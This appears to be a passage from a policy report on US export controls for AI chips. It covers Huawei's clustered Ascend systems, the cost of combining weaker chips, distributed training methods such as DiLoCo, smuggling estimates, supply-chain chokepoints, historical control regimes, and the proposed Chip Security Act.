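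The Chinese company Huawei designed its CloudMatrix 384 system to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The system joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips so closely that programmers can treat them almost as one machine. Its closest Nvidia counterpart, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 much faster chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compared the two when Huawei's system appeared. The figures below come from a Tom's Hardware report on that comparison, *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

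| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip (petaflops) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Peak 16-bit speed of the system (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system was therefore faster by its specifications but used 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. Patel and colleagues themselves put the figure at 2.5 times.

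The larger number of chips also gave CloudMatrix an advantage in memory. A group of older chips will often have more memory, and read from it faster, than a new chip with the same total speed, because memory has improved more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

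Huawei put much of its effort into the interconnect. Twelve of the racks hold 48 servers with eight chips each, and the other four hold only switches. Every server connects to all 112 switch chips in those four racks, which can carry the traffic when all the servers send at full speed. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Developers can therefore spread tensor and expert parallelism over hundreds of chips instead of eight. Links to other CloudMatrix systems carry 50 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 350 inside the system.

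This network needs 6,912 optical transceivers, the parts that convert electrical signals to light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 chips, but according to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never produced the system because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could instead get more performance from better chips. Huawei had no access to such chips, and Patel and colleagues argue that China has enough electricity that the extra power doesn't matter much.

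Zuo and colleagues tested the system by running DeepSeek-R1. Each Ascend chip produced 1,943 tokens a second in the decode stage, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 tokens a second for each of its H800s. The comparison probably overstates the Ascend's relative performance, because DeepSeek's figure came from a public service with uneven demand and Huawei's came from a controlled test. When the engineers cut the permitted delay to 15 milliseconds, the Ascend's output fell to 538 tokens a second. Even so, the test shows that a large group of weaker chips can run a leading model of early 2025 efficiently.

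CloudMatrix is less informative about the American threshold because its chips, Huawei's 910Cs, are well above it. At 0.78 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, the 910C has a TPP of 12,480, or 2.6 times the limit of 4,800. Huawei got most of these chips from a Taiwanese factory through an intermediary. It takes about three 910Cs, or 17 H20s, to match one of the Nvidia chips in the GB200.

### Larger systems from Huawei

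By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The next generation, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* lists the full system at 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops), with more than a petabyte of memory and 160 cabinets covering about 1,000 square metres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, rates the 950 at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei therefore relies even more on joining large numbers of chips than it did with CloudMatrix.

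Huawei said in September that Atlas 950 systems were in commercial use, but this seems to apply mainly to systems that run models rather than train them. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in a question-and-answer session that month that the training version was still being tested (LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*, 2026). He expected large-scale supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

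Huawei has also scaled back some of its plans. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) reported plans for Atlas 950 clusters of over 500,000 chips and for a later system, the Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips. A year later Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, and the Atlas 960 system it presented had 4,096. The smaller Atlas 960 would still match the full Atlas 950's 8 exaflops, because each chip is about twice as fast. New optical parts save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 uses.

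Xu said that tests of training on the 950 had gone well and that many developers would train models on it from 2027. A frontier-scale model trained on an Atlas 950 is therefore more likely to appear in 2027 than in 2026. The best evidence that Ascend chips can train a very large model is Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters. In 2025 the company reported training it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of their peak speed, apparently in ordinary servers. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, said in the same session as Xu that leading models now have about 5 trillion parameters, roughly seven times as many as Pangu Ultra MoE. He expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to attempt models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years.

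### What the extra chips cost

The number of weaker chips needed to match a cluster depends on their peak speed and on utilisation, the share of that speed that they achieve in practice:

n₂ = n₁ × (S₁ ÷ S₂) × (u₁ ÷ u₂)

Here n is the number of chips, S the peak speed of each and u the utilisation. The cluster to be matched has 10,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. The replacement is the H20, which is below the published limits. The H20 price of $12,000 is at the low end of what dealers in China were quoting in 2024. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and an H20 up to 400. The table covers only the chips, not servers, networks, buildings or cooling.

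| | H100s | H20s at the same utilisation | H20s if utilisation falls from 40 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 66,900 | 89,100 |
| Price | $313 million | $800 million | $1,070 million |
| Power | 7 megawatts | 27 megawatts | 36 megawatts |

The buyer pays 2.6 to 3.4 times as much for chips and needs about four to five times as much power. The power has to be available in one place, but it adds little to the total cost. The additional power costs $10 million to $14 million a year at $56 per megawatt-hour, the electricity price Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions in 2025.

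Larger clusters also break down more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With 6.7 times as many chips of the same reliability, an interruption would come about every 28 minutes. Engineers would have to save progress more often and keep more spare chips ready, both of which reduce utilisation.

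A buyer could save money by waiting longer. If 10,000 H100s can train a model in three months, 10,000 H20s would need about 20 months at the same utilisation. Competitors would probably have released a better model by then, but a military user with a fixed problem might not mind.

The newest chips widen the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that controlled chips outperform uncontrolled ones by a factor of 23.6, and that recent changes in American policy could reduce this to 3.54. These ratios are consistent with comparing a chip with a TPP of about 56,000 to the H20 and then to the H200. A buyer limited to H20s would therefore need about 24 of them to match each of the best American chips, while one allowed to import H200s would need about four.

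The cost estimate for Chinese chips is similar. Epoch AI assumes that the training version of Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, which has 6.75 times its peak speed, costs $40,000. The same amount of arithmetic therefore costs 3.4 times as much with Huawei's chips. But two of them match the memory bandwidth of one B300 for the same money, so the disadvantage may be much smaller for running models. It could also be larger than estimated, because Nvidia's more mature software usually achieves higher utilisation.

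Costs like these would not stop a government that badly wanted one large cluster and could get enough chips. They are harder on a company that must replace its chips every few years and compete with rivals who pay a third as much.

### Training over slow links

The estimates so far assume that all the chips are in one place. A builder might spread them out because the American supercomputer rule covers only systems within a limited space, and because the power available at one site is limited. Liao said that Huawei chose the size of its 256,000-chip cluster partly because of how much electricity China's grid plans allow for one data-centre campus.

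Conventional data parallelism is impractical over the internet. In the earlier example, the sites spend 320 seconds exchanging data after every ten-second training step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes to the parameters and continue from a common version. If the sites in the example did this every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and communicate for 320, so their chips would be busy 94 percent of the time.

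Streaming DiLoCo, which DeepMind published in January 2025, further reduces the demands on the link between sites. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, in compressed form, while the chips continue to compute. In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, this cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold with little or no loss of quality.

Other groups have used related methods over real networks. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 in 2024. In 2026 DeepMind tested Decoupled DiLoCo, which keeps training running at the other sites when one is slow or fails. That year Covenant AI completed Covenant-72B with volunteers who could join or leave at any time.

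| Experiment | Parameters | Links between sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | Up to 400 million | Simulated | Same quality with 500 times less communication |
| OpenDiLoCo, 2024 | 1.1 billion | 127 to 935 megabits a second | 5 to 10 percent of computing time lost |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Internet, across three continents | 17 percent lost, or 4 percent with American sites only |
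| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Over 20 times faster than conventional training on such links |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Internet | About 6 percent lost |

These losses measure only how long the chips sat idle. The copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges, so even a busy chip may contribute less to the model's learning than it would in a single data centre. In 2025 Google researchers trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters and found that adding sites made the results worse, but less so as the models grew. If that continues at larger sizes, the method will suit the biggest models best.

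All these runs are small compared with those of the leading laboratories. The arithmetic in a training run is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, roughly eight times as many, and R1 was itself a relatively cheap model when it was released in January 2025.

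### Gaming cards and home computers

Gaming cards are cheap for the arithmetic they do. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D cost about $1,800 when it went on sale in China, and it is about as fast as an H20 in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use for training. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 of these cards, which would have cost about $120 million at that price, less than half as much as the H100s. But each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to other cards, so utilisation on a large model would be much lower, and the buyer would need thousands of servers to hold the cards.

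*FusionAI* (2023), a study of training on consumer hardware, estimated that 50 older RTX 3080 cards could match the output of four H100s. At their rated power, the cards would use 16 kilowatts, compared with 2.8 for the H100s. Memory is a greater difficulty than power, because the usual form of DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model. In 2025 the company Pluralis Research reported avoiding this requirement by dividing a model with billions of parameters into a pipeline across low-end chips and compressing the data that passed between them. The method worked over connections of 80 megabits a second, which many homes have.

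Home computers have enough graphics cards between them for a very large AI training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, would take some 260,000 RTX 4090 Ds working at 30 percent utilisation for 100 days, and gamers own millions of comparable cards. But the owners would have to leave their PCs running day and night, and many home connections send data far more slowly than they receive it. The experiments in the table joined at most a few dozen sites at a time, and Covenant-72B's volunteers contributed servers with data-centre chips, not home PCs.

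The results therefore support the common view for now, but they don't show that it will always hold. In less than three years, the largest model trained with these methods grew from 400 million parameters to 72 billion. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose devices to monitor AI chips under an international agreement, but they still think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. They expect some unmonitored computing to remain available, but not enough to train the most powerful models.

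A company or government trying to get round export limits could do better than home PCs by linking a few data centres by fibre and training across them with DiLoCo or a similar method. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They expect developers to keep using a few large data centres where no restrictions apply, because that is easier, and to spread the work out mainly when they want to hide it.

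## Supply evidence: the 1995 tests applied to AI accelerators

A buyer can combine only as many weaker chips as they can get. In 1995 Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged how hard a computer was to control by its size, its age, how far an owner could expand it, how many were in use, who sold it and what the smallest version cost. They also considered what restricted countries could get from other suppliers. By most of these tests, a single AI accelerator is at least as hard to control as the servers they called uncontrollable. A data centre that can train a leading model is much easier to track, and nearly all the chips in it come from one company's factories.

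### Single chips and data centres

An accelerator is small enough to carry and draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. But developers train leading models on enormous systems, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes machines with more than 100,000 chips that cost billions of dollars. In mid-2026 the largest site known to Epoch AI, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. A site like this is about as hard to hide as a power station. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

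The Stanford study assumed that a server became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when a second-hand market had developed. Applied unchanged in late 2026, that rule would class Nvidia's B200 as uncontrollable, though the chip arrived in late 2024 and has a TPP more than seven times the American limit. Owners seem to keep accelerators longer than they kept servers in the 1990s. For leading chips, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. But restricted chips reached unofficial sellers in China in much less than two years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times investigation from July 2025, which found that the B200 was already widely available there and was the most sought-after restricted chip. The two-year rule therefore overestimates how long a buyer must wait for a few chips, and it doesn't show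 when anyone could get 100,000.

A cluster's owner can easily add servers at first, but electricity eventually limits expansion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total power draw at about twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each need about 200 megawatts. Adding that much power would be noticed, unlike the new processor boards that the owner of a 1995 server could plug in.

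In 1995, manufacturers thought they could track several thousand machines at most. Far more accelerators than that are now in use. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, roughly half of them Nvidia's. But ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their chips are fairly easy to account for. The other 29 percent was still equivalent to about six million H100s, and the total computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

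Much of this equipment passes through intermediaries, which were a main reason manufacturers lost track of computers in the 1990s. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build servers around Nvidia's chips and sell them on. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it visited Megaspeed's sites and counted them. Nvidia could not account for the other 50,000, more than a third of the total, though nobody has proved that they went to China.

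None of the six properties covers cloud rental, because the Stanford study assumed that a user had to possess the machine. A cloud operator can cut off a customer at any time, so it has more control than a manufacturer does over a computer it has sold. But the operator has to know who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce its existing policies without a rule that makes providers identify their customers.

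The price test also gives different results for a single chip and a data centre. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, so the eight in a typical server cost about $270,000, well within the range that Goodman and colleagues took as a sign that a computer would be hard to control. Very few organisations can afford a data centre like New Carlisle.

### How many restricted chips reached China

Estimates of smuggling are a more direct test of the controls than any list of properties. Epoch AI added up the restricted chips allegedly smuggled, using indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, and got the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of these, Megaspeed and a group of Supermicro employees whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court. In the Supermicro indictment,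 prosecutors explicitly state that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages imply that more than half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

Much smuggling presumably goes undetected, so the researchers had to guess how much. They assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. They made a second estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power.

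The table compares this with two earlier estimates, one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) and one by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. All figures are in H100-equivalents, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Made by | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | Zakaria | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
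| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | Zakaria | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same method. That method depends on sellers' claims. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

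Customs records provide a separate check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap does not measure smuggling, but it makes the lowest estimates less likely.

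The median is slightly less than the New Carlisle site's computing power, and well under half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes to OpenAI. The smuggled chips went to many buyers. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A weapons institute that needs a few thousand chips can probably get them. It is unknown whether anyone has gathered 100,000 smuggled chips in one place.

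Buyers typically paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. They would have no reason to pay that much without the controls, so the mark-up is some evidence that the controls have an effect. Replacing H100s with H20s costs more, at 2.6 to 3.4 times as much for the same arithmetic. For a buyer willing to break the law, buying the restricted chip has therefore been cheaper than combining permitted ones.

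### A few factories

The smuggling estimates suggest that some American accelerators reach restricted buyers despite the controls. Equivalent chips from foreign manufacturers, the kind of supply GAO looked for in 1998, are much harder to get.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the smallest features on a chip.

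Some of these parts have few uses outside AI accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the four American designers took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that joins memory to processors. They took only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and PCs use those too. A government can therefore restrict the memory with little effect on ordinary electronics. It could not restrict the processors in Beowulf clusters this way, because office PCs used the same ones.

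The memory shortage also weakens companies' argument from the 1990s that controls cost them sales. All three memory makers have sold almost everything they can produce, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Other buyers are waiting for the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China. But Chinese customers still spend their money elsewhere. Huawei expected $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

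### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much faster chips. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. The estimate depends largely on where Huawei can get memory.

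| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly stockpiled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Huawei will probably use up its share in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The gap in computing power is then the product of two ratios:

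gap = (Nvidia's memory supply ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

This gives about 200 for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 for 2028 (11 × 9). Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so the processor will increasingly be the main obstacle. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC, and without ASML's best machines it will probably not catch up before 2030.

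Chip counts are also a poor guide to how well the chips work. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are similar or lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a figure of 1 to 2 percent of American output in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated 4 percent of Nvidia's output, assuming Huawei would make two million chips.

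Even the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 chip production was apparently only half the actual number. CFR also assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, and called this very aggressive because it was double that estimate. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei made exactly that many. Huawei's share still stayed small because Nvidia grew as well.

### Lewis and the failure of MTOPS

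Several writers have used the history of computer controls to predict what will happen to the controls on AI chips. James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, expects them to fail as the MTOPS thresholds did. He says those thresholds failed because buyers combined chips below the limit and because chips improved so steadily that officials had to keep raising it. He also thinks the restrictions pushed China to invest in its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world. He notes that European companies began to make their own satellite parts after the United States restricted them, and that Turkish companies became major drone exporters after it refused to sell drones to Turkey.

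Huawei's CloudMatrix and DeepSeek's training on H800s support his point about combining chips. But the economics have reversed. In the 1990s, Beowulf clusters cost a fraction as much as commercial supercomputers with the same peak speed, so people built them even where no controls applied. Today, a cluster of H20s costs several times as much as the H100s it replaces, and gaming cards, the one cheap substitute, are poorly suited to large models. Buyers now combine weaker chips because they have to, and they can do so only while they can get enough of them.

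Fast progress soon makes a fixed limit cover ordinary products, as when Nvidia had to slow down a gaming card to sell it in China. In the 1990s this defeated the controls, because progress also put equally good computers in shops everywhere. Progress in accelerators, however, has mostly helped the companies that can use TSMC. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to grow from 6.75 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027, so a fixed limit denies China more each year.

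Lewis's claim about Chinese industry is harder to judge. The timing fits for memory, since China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was due to increase its production of high-bandwidth memory sixfold during 2026, after the United States had cut off foreign supplies. But when the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports. China apparently wanted its own industry whether or not it could buy American chips, so looser controls might not have kept the market for Nvidia.

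### Lind and Mastanduno on CoCom

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compare the controls on China with CoCom, the Cold War export control system. They find that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, that target countries get much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement sets allies against one another. CoCom had all three problems, although its members faced a clear common threat and traded little with the Soviet Union. China is a less obvious threat to American allies and a much more important customer.

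Their best evidence is how the Soviet Union used the technology it got. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union still fell behind, because its factories could not absorb or spread what its agents had obtained. In one case, plant managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify the number and direction of turns. Chinese companies can absorb and spread technology, so controls that leak as badly as CoCom's did would achieve less against China.

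This argument is stronger for knowledge than for chips. A country that obtains a design or a manufacturing method can keep using it, but a smuggled accelerator adds only its own computing power and needs replacing after a few years. Huawei's stockpile of memory, for example, is dwindling. The argument about allies is harder to answer. Because so few companies supply the essential parts, the United States needs only a few governments to cooperate, but it needs all of them. If the Netherlands or South Korea stopped cooperating, much of China's disadvantage could disappear.

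Lind and Mastanduno allow that CoCom may have been useful. They cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, that restrictions contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030 and attributes much of the disadvantage to export controls. If Epoch is right, the controls on China are producing a similar delay, whose value depends on how each side uses the time.

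### The case that AI chips are different

Supporters of the controls reply that even ten thousand chips are now too few to matter, because AI depends on scale. Feith argues that developers with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so even a country with plenty of chips loses ground to one with far more. CFR calculates that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. In the 1990s, by contrast, a weapons institute needed only enough computing power for a particular problem, and Commerce officials thought that ten machines might meet many of China's needs.

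The production figures support this for competition between AI companies, but they are less relevant to a user with a fixed task. The Stanford study's lower bound was an absolute amount of computing power, and by that measure China's position improves every year even while its share shrinks. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a small part of world output by then, but more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026. A military that wants to run an existing model, rather than train the best one, would have ample computing power.

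The argument from scale also depends on the United States not selling China the chips itself. Officials had approved 879,000 chips for China by May 2026. If most of them are H200s, which are as fast as H100s, delivering them all would roughly match Huawei's entire production for the year and exceed the median estimate of the total smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

### Location checks and the defence bill

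Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make accelerators easier to track. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose the mechanism, such as periodic inspections or a signal from the chip.

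The signal would revive the tagging that GAO's experts discussed in 2000, but it need not depend on the chip reporting its own position honestly. A trusted server can send the chip a question and time the answer. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance is at most

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A slow connection can make it seem farther away but never nearer, as long as nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. This is accurate enough to show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is using it.

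The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

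Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects to inspections on known dates because owners can move chips in or out beforehand. She thinks inspections should be random, and that a year is too long to wait. Location checks would help most with the large number of chips and the dealers between manufacturer and user. They would not limit how many chips a buyer connects at an approved site, or show officials who rents them.

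In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the two other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, for at least 18 months.

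Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last they needed to be added to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By 4 December, the bill's text had not appeared and none of the three measures was law. If the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 in its March form, exporters may not have to secure their chips until December 2027. The requirement would cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exported or transferred them.
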